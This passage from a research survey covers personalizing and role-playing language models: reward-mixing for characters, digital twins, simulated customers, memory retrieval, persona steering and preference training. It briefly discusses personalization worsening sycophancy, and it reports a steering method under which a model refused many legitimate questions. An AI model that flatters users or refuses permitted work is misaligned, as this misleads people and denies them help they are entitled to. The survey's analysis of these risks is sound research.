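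In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) calls the empirical evidence mixed and analyzes mathematically when personalization should work. As in Meta Reward Modeling, each user's reward is modeled as a personal set of weights on shared features of a reply. Kang measures regret, the total reward users lose when the system recommends a reply other than their best one. Regret stays bounded if the users' weights, taken together, cover every direction in the features that could change which reply is best. Otherwise, it keeps growing at least logarithmically for every learning method in a broad class. For example, if everyone in the data weighs brevity and warmth in the same proportion, the system can learn only their combined score from users' choices and can't separate the two qualities. The proof assumes that one reply is clearly best for each user and prompt, an assumption real users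 would often dispute.

Simulated users can add diversity when there are too few real ones. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight good answers to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of weights on those ten scores. Among 1,000 such users, one answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. When the researchers instead gave a reward model 500 written personas, one answer won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts. The weighted users disagree more, but Zollo and colleagues do not claim that they resemble real people. Any method that assumes users are weighted mixtures also has an advantage on this data, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work on humans.

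A reward model's accuracy at predicting users' choices may also be a poor predictor of whether users get better replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models by test accuracy and by the quality of the replies they help to produce, then compares the two rankings. For the PRISM-based test, the rank correlation was 0.09 when the reward model picked the best of several replies and 0.14 when it guided reinforcement learning. For the benchmark's own test, the correlations were higher but still low, at 0.26 and 0.37.

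*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) provides some direct evidence on generated text. On all nine datasets, the replies a personalized ranker picked from 64 candidates were closer to the reference text than those picked by four general reward models. The margin was 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap. The reward models were not trained specifically on these users, so they are weaker baselines than the unpersonalized model in the table above.

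### An innkeeper with two scores

Many products need both a convincing character and a satisfied user. For example, a player who likes friendly conversation might ask a gruff innkeeper in a fantasy game for a room. The innkeeper could reply curtly ("Upstairs. Coin first.") or warmly ("Come in, friend, and sit by the fire!"). One reward model could score how well each reply fits the character, and another could score how much this player would like it.

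| Reply | Character score | User score |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | 2 | 0.5 |
| Warm | 0 | 1.5 |

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, with weight w on the user and 1 − w on the character:

curt = 2(1 − w) + 0.5w = 2 − 1.5w

warm = 0(1 − w) + 1.5w = 1.5w

The totals are equal when 2 = 3w, or w = 2/3. The innkeeper is curt below that weight and friendly above it. If the model chooses between the replies with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the change is gradual: he is curt 62% of the time at w = 0.5 and 40% at w = 0.8. A player who returns to the inn several times would find him curt on some visits and friendly on others, so he would seem like two different men.

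The tipping point also depends on the player. It equals the gap in character scores divided by the sum of the character and user gaps, here 2 / (2 + 1). A player who chooses friendly replies more consistently will have a larger gap in fitted user scores. If that gap doubles to 2, the innkeeper turns friendly at w = 1/2. At any fixed weight above zero, a strong enough player preference will override the character.

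Developers can end up with a weighted sum without choosing one. Suppose they train a model to play the innkeeper and then train it further on this player's preferences, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result, as with DPO, weights each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the user's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model's probabilities follow the character scores, this equals a weighted sum with w = 1 / (1 + β). The innkeeper stops favoring the curt reply when β falls below 0.5. At β = 0.1, w is about 0.91, and the curt reply has a probability of roughly 0.03%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but it pushes the model in that direction.

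The alternative is to use the character's preferences to rule out replies, and the user's taste only to choose among the rest. Suppose the model also writes a third reply, in which the innkeeper grumbles about the mud on the player's boots and shoves a bowl of stew across the counter. This reply scores 1.8 for character and 1.2 for the user. If replies need a character score of at least 1.5, the warm reply is ruled out, however much the player likes friendliness, and the player gets the grumbling one.

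The weighted sum also works better with the stew reply available, because it ranks that reply first for any w between about 0.22 and 0.86. So part of the apparent conflict between fitting the character and fitting the user comes from having too few candidates, and generating more replies may help as much as tuning the weight.

A cutoff also has drawbacks. Character scores contain errors, and a reply that scores 1.49 is hardly worse than one that scores 1.51. If no reply passes, the system needs a fallback, such as the reply with the highest character score. A strict cutoff could also narrow each character to the behavior that the reward model scores highly. But when several replies are in character, the system can choose the one that best suits the audience without distorting the character.

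For these reasons the cutoff seems the better default when developers promise users a particular character. A tutor playing Socrates can use football examples for a pupil who loves football, but he should keep asking questions even if the pupil would rather have the answers. A weighted sum makes more sense when the persona is just a pleasant style for an assistant and nobody would mind if it softened. Safety rules should be separate from both formulas, because neither a character's cruelty nor a user's taste for it should override them.

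### Cases that blur the line

**A digital twin of the user.** *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the user is the character. It infers a person's traits from conversation and has a model play that person in a virtual town. The profile has 22 dimensions, including openness, loneliness and attachment style. The system updates its numerical estimates with each new piece of evidence, giving more weight to evidence it is more confident in. Suppose the estimate of someone's extraversion is 0.5 with a variance of 0.1, and a new conversation suggests 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9. The system treats the new evidence as having a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so both count equally and the estimate becomes 0.65 with a variance of 0.05.

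A model that acts as a real person's twin is role-playing by Tseng and colleagues' definition, since it takes on that person's persona. It should answer as the person would, even when the person would rather not hear it. Someone with a short temper, for example, may give a low rating to an accurate imitation of that temper. Developers who collect ratings for a twin therefore need to ask "Would you say this?" rather than "Do you like this?". Records of what the person really did would be better than ratings.

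Lin and colleagues describe a loop that updates the profile with evidence from simulated interactions, to keep it current as the person changes. This is risky because a twin that is more talkative than the person will produce talkative conversations, and if these count as evidence, the profile will move further from the person. Correcting the profile requires evidence from the person's own behaviour.

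The case becomes harder when a twin acts on its owner's behalf. A shy person's twin that negotiates a salary could accept the first offer, as its owner would, or hold out for more, as its owner would want. The developer has to decide whether the twin should imitate its owner or serve the owner's goals, and the same training data could support either.

Companies test customer-service systems on language models that play customers. These "simulated users" are characters, despite the name, and should not be trained to be pleasant. If a real customer would swear and hang up, the simulated one should too, or the test will make the system look better than it is.

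*Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova et al., 2026) compared two ways of describing such customers. One used ordinary descriptions of their traits and motives. The other set levels, from none to high, for eight features of their language, such as hedging, politeness and filler words, and added rules against sounding like an assistant. The paper measured how much more alike conversations with the same customer were than conversations with different customers. With ordinary descriptions, the customers were almost indistinguishable. The specified levels made them moderately distinct for most models, though some of the Gemini models hardly changed. Even customers who matched their specifications did not always sound natural.

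A simulated customer has to make decisions as well as speak in the right style. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) takes 300 questions that call for a choice, such as "Would you marry me?", from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*. Annotators who knew the character's age, gender and relationship to the speaker listed an average of 3.5 further traits per question that could change the answer, although only 59% of one annotator's traits appeared on another's list. If a profile doesn't mention whether a customer cares about price, the model still has to decide whether to buy, and its decision is weak evidence about real customers. An author can invent a missing trait for a fictional character, but inventing one for a simulation of a real person makes the result unreliable as evidence of what that person would do.

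A user who writes a profile for a sarcastic companion may later give a thumbs-down to one of its sarcastic replies. She is both the character's author and its audience, so she may mean that the reply was out of character or that it hurt her. The first complaint calls for a more accurate portrayal, and the second for a kinder reply or a kinder companion. A system that feeds every thumbs-down into a single reward function will gradually remove the sarcasm she asked for.

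The user is both the only authority on the companion's character and the person rating its replies, so there is no separate canon to check a reply against. But the system can treat her profile edits as changes to the character and, when she rates a reply, ask whether it was out of character or just unwelcome. If a sarcastic reply was unwelcome, the system should use that rating to choose among sarcastic replies, and change how sarcastic the companion is only if she says so.

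Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization may worsen sycophancy, because a model that learns a person's preferences also learns what that person most wants to hear. Sycophancy is harder to spot in role-play because agreement can be in character; a courtier who flatters everyone, for example, should agree with the player.

A simple test is to keep the profile fixed and change the user. Suppose the gruff innkeeper hates the king's taxes, and one player complains about them while another defends them. The innkeeper may be ruder to the second player, but he should hold the same opinion with both. If he agrees with both players, the user's preferences have replaced his own. The courtier can agree with both and still pass, because doing so fits his profile.

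Sometimes the player says, "Agree with me about the taxes." If the line is part of the story, the innkeeper can refuse, and probably will. If the player is stepping outside the story to change it, the request changes the innkeeper's profile, and an innkeeper who then praises the king is in character. The words are the same in both cases, so the interface needs a separate way to give instructions about the story, such as an editable profile or a marker for speaking out of character.

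## Describing a character in the prompt

An editable profile is one part of a longer prompt, which the application assembles again for every reply. A short prompt for the gruff innkeeper might read:

> You are Odo Brack, keeper of the Lantern, an inn on the north road. You are sixty-one, a widower and a former soldier. You are honest about money, hate the king's taxes, and are slow to warm to people. Last spring a tax collector took your mule and left you a receipt. If anyone mentions the siege of Harrow, you change the subject. You talk like this: "Upstairs. Coin first." "Boots off, or you sleep with the horses." The player is Wren, a courier who has stayed twice and paid both times. It is a snowy night, one room is left, and a tax collector is asleep by the fire. Reply in one to three sentences, and put actions between asterisks. Never speak or act for Wren.

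The name contributes little here, because no book mentions Odo Brack. The name "Sherlock Holmes" would bring in what the model learned about Holmes in pre-training. The profile gives Odo's facts and traits, the scene gives him something to react to, and the sample lines show a voice that is hard to describe with adjectives. The memory gives a reason for one of his opinions. The format line lets the game's software separate speech from action.

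The line about the siege is a conditional rule. With "honest about money", the model has to infer what Odo would do in each case, whereas a rule states it. The character cards in *ANIMASK* contain a section of such rules, along with skills the character lacks, facts only the character knows, and facts the character does not know. The last list has a weakness, because telling the model that its character doesn't know a secret requires putting the secret in the prompt.

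*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a games laboratory at the Chinese company Kuaishou, recommends a fixed template. Character creators write differently, so their prompts vary in quality, and a model trained on one layout can handle any new character described in it. The template includes the player's nickname, gender and relationship to the character, so that the character greets a friend casually and a stranger politely. Wren's entry records what Odo knows about Wren, not what the player enjoys, so this differs from per-user preference tuning.

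Some parts of the prompt can disappear during a chat. SillyTavern, a program for role-play chat, sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario with every request. By default it drops the sample messages once the chat history fills the available space, so in a long conversation the prompt may no longer include examples of how the character talks.

The layout of a character description seems to matter mainly for small models. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) wrote up the same characters as a narrative summary, a profile card, and a structured record of how each one behaves in recurring situations, with instructions for consulting it. In seven small models, the summary and the card never differed by more than 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while the structured record beat the summary by 0.2 to 0.5. In two much larger models, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max,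 the structured record changed the score by 0.02 or less. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Retrieving lines and memories

Like CHARMAP, many systems store the source text separately and fetch a few passages for each reply. An early example is the system that Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) describe in *ChatHaruhi*, named after an anime heroine. They started from a prompt that fans were already using, which told the model to act like a character and to "know all of the knowledge" of that character. This fails if the model barely remembers the work, and it does little to stop invention. Their system works as follows:

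1. It cuts scripts and novels into short scenes, each containing at least one exchange with the character.
2. An embedding model turns every scene into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a user writes a message q, the system embeds it too and selects the scenes whose vectors are closest in direction (cosine similarity), up to about 1,500 tokens.
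4. The model receives the character instructions s, the selected scenes D(q), up to 1,200 tokens of chat history H, and the message.

The reply then comes from p(reply | s, D(q), H, q). Li and colleagues also had to tell the model to reuse the character's original lines, because chat models tended to avoid repeating text from the prompt. They put personality notes at the end of the instructions, where the notes countered the model's own style more effectively.

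The abstract reports that automatic and human evaluations favour the method, but the body describes both evaluations as unfinished and offers only sample replies for three characters. Even so, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model that uses the same design, retrieving a character's past lines from about 80,000 dialogues covering more than a thousand characters. Users can upload a small set of dialogues to create their own characters.

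Searching for text that resembles the message can miss the reasons for a decision, as in the question about Jaime Lannister. It can also find information the character doesn't have. Inspector Lestrade is not in the room when Holmes deduces a messenger's background at Baker Street, but a search of the whole book will still put the deduction in the prompt of a model playing Lestrade.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a memory system called ReverieMem to prevent this. It prepares three stores from a novel:

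- First-person summaries of the scenes each character was present for.
- Facts, each with a list of the characters who could know it. A character may have taken part, watched, belonged to an organisation where the fact was public, or simply lived in a world where everyone knows it.
- Patterns of speech and behaviour for particular situations, such as Lestrade's cautious deference to Holmes, with excerpts from the book.

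To answer a question, ReverieMem first finds relevant scenes from the character's past. It then generates search queries for the missing details, searches only the facts the character could know, and repeats this until it has enough or reaches a limit. Finally, it writes the reply in a pattern that suits the character's emotional state. If the memories do not support an answer, the character has to admit to not knowing, in his own voice.

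Tang and colleagues tested this with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them, and the right choice for the other 1,944 was to decline. The combined score is a harmonic mean weighted by the number of questions, so a system that always answers or always declines scores badly. Every system ran on GPT-5-mini.

| System | Correct when the character could know | Correctly declined | Combined score |
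|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval from the book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best earlier system | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without limits on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |

Ordinary retrieval made the characters better informed but much worse at declining questions they shouldn't be able to answer. ReverieMem's lead is partly due to the test's design, because the labels that restrict its search also determine which questions a character should decline, and no other system had them. The last row gives a fairer comparison with BookWorld, with the lead shrinking from about 35 points to 14. The full result does show that accurate labels work, which is useful to an author willing to check them.

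ReverieMem's benefits for storytelling depend on the model. With four of the five models tested, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred ReverieMem's stories on every measure to those written from a plain profile. With the fifth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReverieMem won only 30% of comparisons on fidelity to the character when the stories had no script to follow.

Conversations create memories too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, store events both as neutral facts and as the character's interpretation of them. If a user mentions gaming late at night, a psychologist character records that fact and also the interpretation "behavioral fatigue". On their own test set, the system's recall of the interpretations needed for a reply was 0.73, against 0.41 for the best of eight existing memory systems, which aim to store neutral facts and were not trained on this dataset. Recall of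 the facts themselves was much closer, at 0.77 against 0.74.

### The name or the description

A prompt for a famous character supplies both a description and a name familiar from the model's training data. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two. They replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restored it in the replies before grading. Other characters kept their names, so a prompt for Harry Potter still mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione.

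One of their two tests was CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, on which a reward model scores replies from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for consistency with the character:

| Model | With the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Only GPT-4o's fall is statistically significant. Most of it came from the behaviour score, which dropped from 2.84 to 2.61. On the second benchmark, RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of replies in both orders. The replies written with the name won more often for all three models.

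Peng and Chen conclude that names carry a lot of hidden information and that earlier benchmarks partly measured memory. The CharacterEval results support a weaker claim, since the scores of two of the three models hardly changed. The descriptions may have been good enough without the name, or the models may have recognised the characters anyway. In one sample reply, a model playing Draco Malfoy without being given his name still mocks Longbottom and insults Potter with a slur from the books. Peng and Chen acknowledge that friends' names, nicknames and famous traits can reveal who a character is. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing a name, which is probably smaller than the effect of removing everything the model remembers about the character.

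Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare replies generated with and without the character's name and rate their consistency with each other out of ten. Qwen3-8B's replies scored 8.67 in English and 8.08 in Chinese with the narrative summary, and 8.97 and 8.73 with the structured record. A more detailed description seems to make the name matter less.

Peng and Chen then tried to compensate for the missing name by adding a personality type to the prompt. They used the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people into sixteen types with four-letter codes such as INTJ. They took each character's type from three sources: a 60-item questionnaire that the model completed in character, the model's answers to open questions, as classified by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and fans' votes on the Personality Database website.

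On the 43 CharacterEval characters with fan votes, GPT-4o's consistency score rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the questionnaire, 2.96 with the interview and 2.88 with the votes. Gemini's score rose by at most 0.04, and Llama's fell by about 0.01. On this measure, the benefit is clear only for GPT-4o, the model that had lost most without the name, although Peng and Chen describe the benefit as consistent.

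The questionnaire result is surprising because the model inferred the four-letter personality type from the same anonymous profile, so the label added no facts about the character. It still did at least as well as the type chosen by fans' votes. Perhaps the label helps by condensing a long profile into a short instruction about manner. If so, adding one could improve a flat portrayal, though it would also introduce a stereotype.

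### Contrasting the persona with the default Assistant

Some characters conflict with the model's training as the default Assistant, and a better description may not be enough to make the model play them well. A model told to play a six-year-old will still give the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the Assistant's influence during generation, without any training.

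For each new token, they run the model twice on the same conversation. One run has the persona prompt and the other has a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run produces logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The method combines them:

z = z_persona + α (z_persona − z_default)

The strength α is a number the developer chooses, and zero gives ordinary generation. In terms of probabilities, the formula amounts to

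p ∝ p_persona × (p_persona / p_default)^α

A token becomes more likely if the persona prompt favours it more than the default prompt does.

Suppose the child's answer can begin with "1,538" or "really", as in "really, really hot". The persona prompt gives these logits of 2 and 1, so the answer begins with "1,538" 73% of the time. The default prompt gives them logits of 5 and 0. With α at 1, the new logits are 2 + (2 − 5) = −1 and 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, so the answer begins with "really" 95% of the time.

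Dong and colleagues tested five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-14B:

| Strength α | Maths accuracy as a weak student | Maths accuracy as a strong student | Gap from the target reading level, in school grades | Prompts with every formatting rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.5% | 3.4 | 66.9% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 68.0% |
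| 2 | 11.0% | 75.5% | 1.8 | 61.0% |

Without the contrast, the weak student was almost as good at maths as the strong one. A contrast strength of 1 separated them with few side effects. The study treats lower accuracy as better for the weak student, which is too simple because real weak students get many questions right. At a strength of 2, the strong student also did worse, and four of the five models followed formatting rules less often than without the contrast. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and going higher only for behaviour that strongly opposes the Assistant's training.

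The paper also tested models that had to stay within one subject, such as medicine. Raising α from 0 to 2 increased Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but cut its acceptance of legitimate ones from 99% to 44%. The paper's text describes acceptance as stable, despite this drop in its own figures. When the default prompt was replaced with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything, the model still accepted 97% of legitimate questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones. This version was much worse at catching disguised off-topic questions.

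The method takes about twice the computation and needs access to the logits, which many commercial models don't provide. It also amplifies everything the persona prompt changes, including any stereotype the model attaches to the role. At a high strength, Odo might growl in every sentence. None of the five benchmarks compares a fictional character's choices with the canon, so the results show that the method can weaken the Assistant's habits, but not that it makes the character more accurate.

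### What an assigned role gains and costs

People also assign roles to get better work from a model, for example by asking it to review a plan "as a security engineer". In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took such requests from real chat logs and wrote each one with and without the role. Both versions had the same task and the same checkable rules, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation to a total of three to five turns. The study covers professional and social roles but not fictional characters.

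A program checked the rules, and an LLM judge marked the rest against checklists written without reference to the role. The table gives the change in percentage points when the model had a role:

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | All rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen3.5 models | +18 to +20 | +13 to +16 | −25 to −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | +10 | −20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | +4 | −29 |
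| Llama 3.3 70B | +1 | +4 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −5 | −17 |

In one case, a model was asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, it described a generic prediction pipeline. When "as a data scientist" was added to the prompt, it dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that standard fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury.

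Qwen models gained the most, and a Qwen model was also the main judge and the simulated user. Judges from three other companies still found gains in depth and procedure on a sample of 200 pairs, and these gains remained after adjusting for length. The evidence that models followed instructions less well is stronger, since all eight models showed the drop and measuring it did not depend on a judge. Compliance fell more for rules about the content of the answer than for rules about its outer structure.

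Roles also slightly increased unsupported details in most models. Ji and colleagues classified 321 such failures from the largest Qwen model and found that a third were statistics and a quarter were named entities or institutions. The increase disappeared after they adjusted for answer length, so it seems to come from longer answers, which leave more room for invention.

How much that matters depends on the persona. A made-up statistic from a cardiologist is dangerous, but an innkeeper in a game is expected to make up details like the price of oats. Formatting errors can also spoil a game. An early version of the KuaiRP model sometimes marked actions incorrectly, so the game could not display them. Software that depends on Odo's asterisks should check for them before showing his reply.

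## Training a model on a character's words and choices

A prompt has room for only a few of a character's lines, and it must include the character's description again for every reply. Training can use thousands of the character's lines and decisions, and it stores the result in the model's weights.

### Imitating a character's words

The first methods used supervised fine-tuning on text written to sound like the character. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. Few people leave behind enough dialogue to train on, so the researchers used a language model to propose scenes from a biography of each figure and write them as scripts with speech and private thoughts. They then trained a small Llama model to write the character's part. They also added "protective" scenes, in which the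 character is baffled by questions about subjects outside their world, such as programming. Without these scenes, a model playing Beethoven might explain how to write Python code.

Each new character needed another training run. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* with Ditto, a method that trains one model to play many characters. Ditto starts from encyclopedia entries on about 4,000 characters. The model writes questions that each character could answer and others that the character could not, then answers them with the entry in its prompt. It then trains on its own answers with most of the entry removed. In tests with teacher models of different sizes, even smaller teachers could pass on a style of role-play, but the trained model's knowledge of the characters stayed limited by what it knew before training.

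In both methods, a language model wrote the lines, so the portrayal depends on that model's guesses about the character. The data also has no labels for wrong replies, so the eloquent Valjean who hires a lawyer could pass as a good example.

### Learning from a character's choices

ACTOR, the system that Gao and colleagues built, trains on decisions. It extracts them from 143 literary works with the help of a language model:

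1. The model divides each book into scenes and lists the characters' actions. An action must be a decision to which the character had plausible alternatives. Refusals, promises, lies and deliberate silences count, but routine movements and decorative gestures do not.
2. It records the thought behind each action, which must have support in the text, and the reaction that followed, as far as the character could perceive it.
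3. It puts the scenes in the order in which they happen in the story, moving a flashback only if the text supports the change.
4. It marks an action as key if the choice changed something lasting. A second check looks for the consequences in later scenes and removes the mark if it finds none.
5. It writes a profile from what the book reveals before the character's first action, and rewrites the profile when later experiences change the character durably.

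For every action, the model also writes three alternatives that would be plausible in the scene but go against the character's personality, values, goals or style. It then rewrites these alternatives to match the real action in length, form and register, so that a quotation is compared with other quotations. Training uses the alternative closest in length to the real action as the rejected response. Real and rejected actions both have a median length of 13 words.

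This gives 270,856 preference pairs from 115 of the books. The model is given the character's current profile, earlier key actions, recent scenes and the present scene, with names replaced by placeholders, and is trained to prefer the character's real action.

DPO alone can widen the gap between the real action and the false one while making both less likely. Its loss is the same whether their log-probabilities change by +2 and −3, as in the earlier example, or by −2 and −7. Gao and colleagues therefore add a term for the likelihood of the real action A, which has n tokens:

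loss = DPO loss − (α / n) log π(A | x)

If the action has 20 tokens and α is 1, the new term is 0.1 lower than at the start in the first case and 0.1 higher in the second, so training favours the first. The researchers set α to 1 for the Qwen models and 0.25 for Llama.

The test set has 17,560 questions, each with the real action and its three alternatives. About two thirds come from the last fifth of each character's story in the training books, and the rest come from 28 books that the models had not trained on.

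| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Unseen books, before | Unseen books, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.15% | 78.04% | 70.59% | 77.63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.34% | 80.20% | 71.43% | 80.14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 76.96% | 86.00% | 76.79% | 85.68% |

The gains on unseen books are nearly as large as the gains overall, so the models did not just memorise how particular people behave. Supplying titles and names raised the trained models' scores by less than two points.

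CoSER-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for role-play on dialogue from novels, scored 57.41%, about 12 points below the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. HER-32B, another role-playing model, scored 65.65%, while the general-purpose Qwen-3-32B scored 78.30%.

These results suggest that practice at talking like characters does not teach a model to predict what they will do. They are weaker evidence that such practice makes those predictions worse. The test requires a single-letter answer, and training a model to write scenes may make it worse at multiple-choice questions of any kind. The accuracy figures do not separate wrong letters from replies with no letter. CoSER 70B scored 93% on LifeChoice, another four-way test of decisions, which suggests that a model can learn from dialogue and still choose well, though CoSER 70B is a much larger model. Gao and colleagues warn against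 reading the scores as proof of weaker role-playing.

Their test of open-ended conversation supports that caution. GPT-5.6-Luna scored the conversations out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 7.4 in its ordinary form and 17.3 after training on choices, while CoSER-8B, which was trained on dialogue from the same starting point, averaged 19.8. For fidelity to the character, the choice-trained model scored 21.1 and CoSER-8B scored 30.8. Dialogue training therefore produced a model that was better at conversation but worse at prediction.

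Models that learned to choose better did not always portray characters more faithfully either. Training almost doubled the fidelity score of Qwen-2.5-7B, from 21.9 to 41.1. But it lowered the score of Qwen-2.5-14B from 43.0 to 38.5, even though that model had gained the most on the four-way test. In one scene from *Wuthering Heights*, the trained 7B model, playing the housekeeper Ellen Dean, offered Heathcliff broth and then, still labelled as Ellen, spoke his lines refusing it.

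### Clues in the wrong answers

A model might pass the four-way test by recognising which options another model invented. One published question, recognisably based on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, is about a young law student who meets the daughter of the baronet whose title he will inherit. He can behave agreeably, regard her with open disdain, defer slavishly to her father, or press her hand with "ardent presumption". According to the profile, nothing is yet known of his temperament. His one recorded action is a cool response to the baronet's overtures, which suggests disdain, if anything. But the question is easy because the correct option, behaving agreeably, is the only one without a disapproving word. In another question, a chambermaid can promise to keep a secret, hint greedily at payment, answer haughtily or speak eagerly.

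Matching the length of the options does not remove this kind of clue. Success on unseen books does not rule it out either, because the same process generated the false options for those books. The models were also trained on a quarter of a million false options from this process, labelled as wrong.

If the models saw only the four options, any accuracy above 25% would come from the wording or from general plausibility. Gao and colleagues do not report this test, but they did remove parts of the context. Accuracy fell without the profile or the recent scenes, so the trained models do use information about the character. Removing the earlier key actions changed the two Qwen models' scores by at most half a point and slightly improved Llama's. The nine-point gain therefore probably reflects both better knowledge of how characters behave and better detection of invented options, in unknown proportions.

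Taking the wrong options from other characters, as HEART-Bench does, would help here because no model would have to write an option that is meant to be wrong. Having one model rewrite both the real action and the false ones would also remove some differences in style.

ACTOR takes its preferred answers from the character's choices in the canon, but its rejected answers are based on a language model's prediction of what the character would not do.

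### Why one score for one reply is unreliable

Most role-play prompts have no single correct reply. If a player tells Odo, the gruff innkeeper, that the stew is cold, dozens of replies would suit his character. To improve such replies with reinforcement learning, developers often have an LLM judge score each one. *CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with these scores. Criteria such as "stays in character" are vague, so two quite different replies can receive the same score. The same reply may also get 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 or 0.9 on another.

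A common training algorithm makes this noise worse. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and the algorithm turns each reply's reward r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four equally good replies happen to score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a meaningless difference of 0.02 count as much as a real one of 0.6.

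Ye and colleagues' alternative, comparative policy optimization, has the judge score the whole group of replies together, relative to each other. The rest of the algorithm stays much the same, apart from a penalty for overlong replies. The researchers tested this joint scoring on 50 conversations with five candidate replies each. It raised the judges' correlation with human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen-2.5-72B, the judge they used in training.

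The effect on the trained models was small. On CharacterEval's five-point scale, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 3.29 after supervised fine-tuning to 3.30 with GRPO and 3.36 with the comparative method. Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B finished with the same scores they had after fine-tuning, 3.38 and 3.20. Three graduate students preferred the comparative version of the 7B model in conversation, but they agreed with each other only moderately.

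The researchers got larger gains by using the group scores to choose DPO pairs, with the best reply in each group as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. Qwen-2.5-7B then reached 3.47 and Llama-3-8B 3.49, well above their scores with comparative policy optimization itself. This is probably because the judge can identify the best and worst of 16 replies more reliably than it can judge how far apart the other 14 are. For Qwen, pairs chosen by scoring each reply separately gave no gain on CharacterEval, so its improvement came from comparing replies. For Llama, pairs chosen by separate scoring already reached 3.44.

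In this method, a language model labels the replies by applying written criteria. If it favors replies that differ from what the character would say, having it compare replies will make its labels more consistent but will not correct that bias.

### Reward models for role-play

Developers can also train a reward model on comparisons made specifically for role-play. In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators compare replies separately on consistency with the character's identity and background and on attractiveness, which covers emotional expression, style and interactivity. They collected between 4,600 and 4,900 pairs for each criterion.

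An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model learned little from these pairs. On characters it had not seen in training, its agreement with human labels was about chance, at 50.8% for consistency and 52.0% for attractiveness.

The researchers' remedy uses the fact that a reward model is still a language model underneath and can assign probabilities to text. Let M be the log-probability it gives to the preferred reply A minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected reply B. Fang and colleagues call M the act-adaptive margin and subtract it inside the usual loss:

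loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − M)

If the model already assigns A a higher probability than B, M is positive and the rewards have to differ by more to reach the same loss. If it assigns B a higher probability, M is negative and training pushes the rewards apart less strongly, on the assumption that the label may be wrong. With a reward gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 if M is 1, and 0.13 if M is −1. A small additional term preserves the model's ability to write role-play, since the margin would otherwise become meaningless.

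| Reward model | Agreement on consistency | Agreement on attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| With the margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| With the margin and the writing term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| With additional self-labelled pairs | 69.4% | 68.2% |

These figures average over familiar and new characters. The 13-point improvement is large, but the final model still disagrees with people on almost a third of pairs.

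The theory behind the margin also has a drawback in role-play. The miserly innkeeper should send a penniless traveller to the stables, but a model with the default Assistant's habits may find a generous reply more likely. The margin would then treat the correct label as probable noise and weaken it. The model could therefore learn least from the pairs in which a character differs most from the Assistant. Fang and colleagues do not break down their results in a way that would test this.

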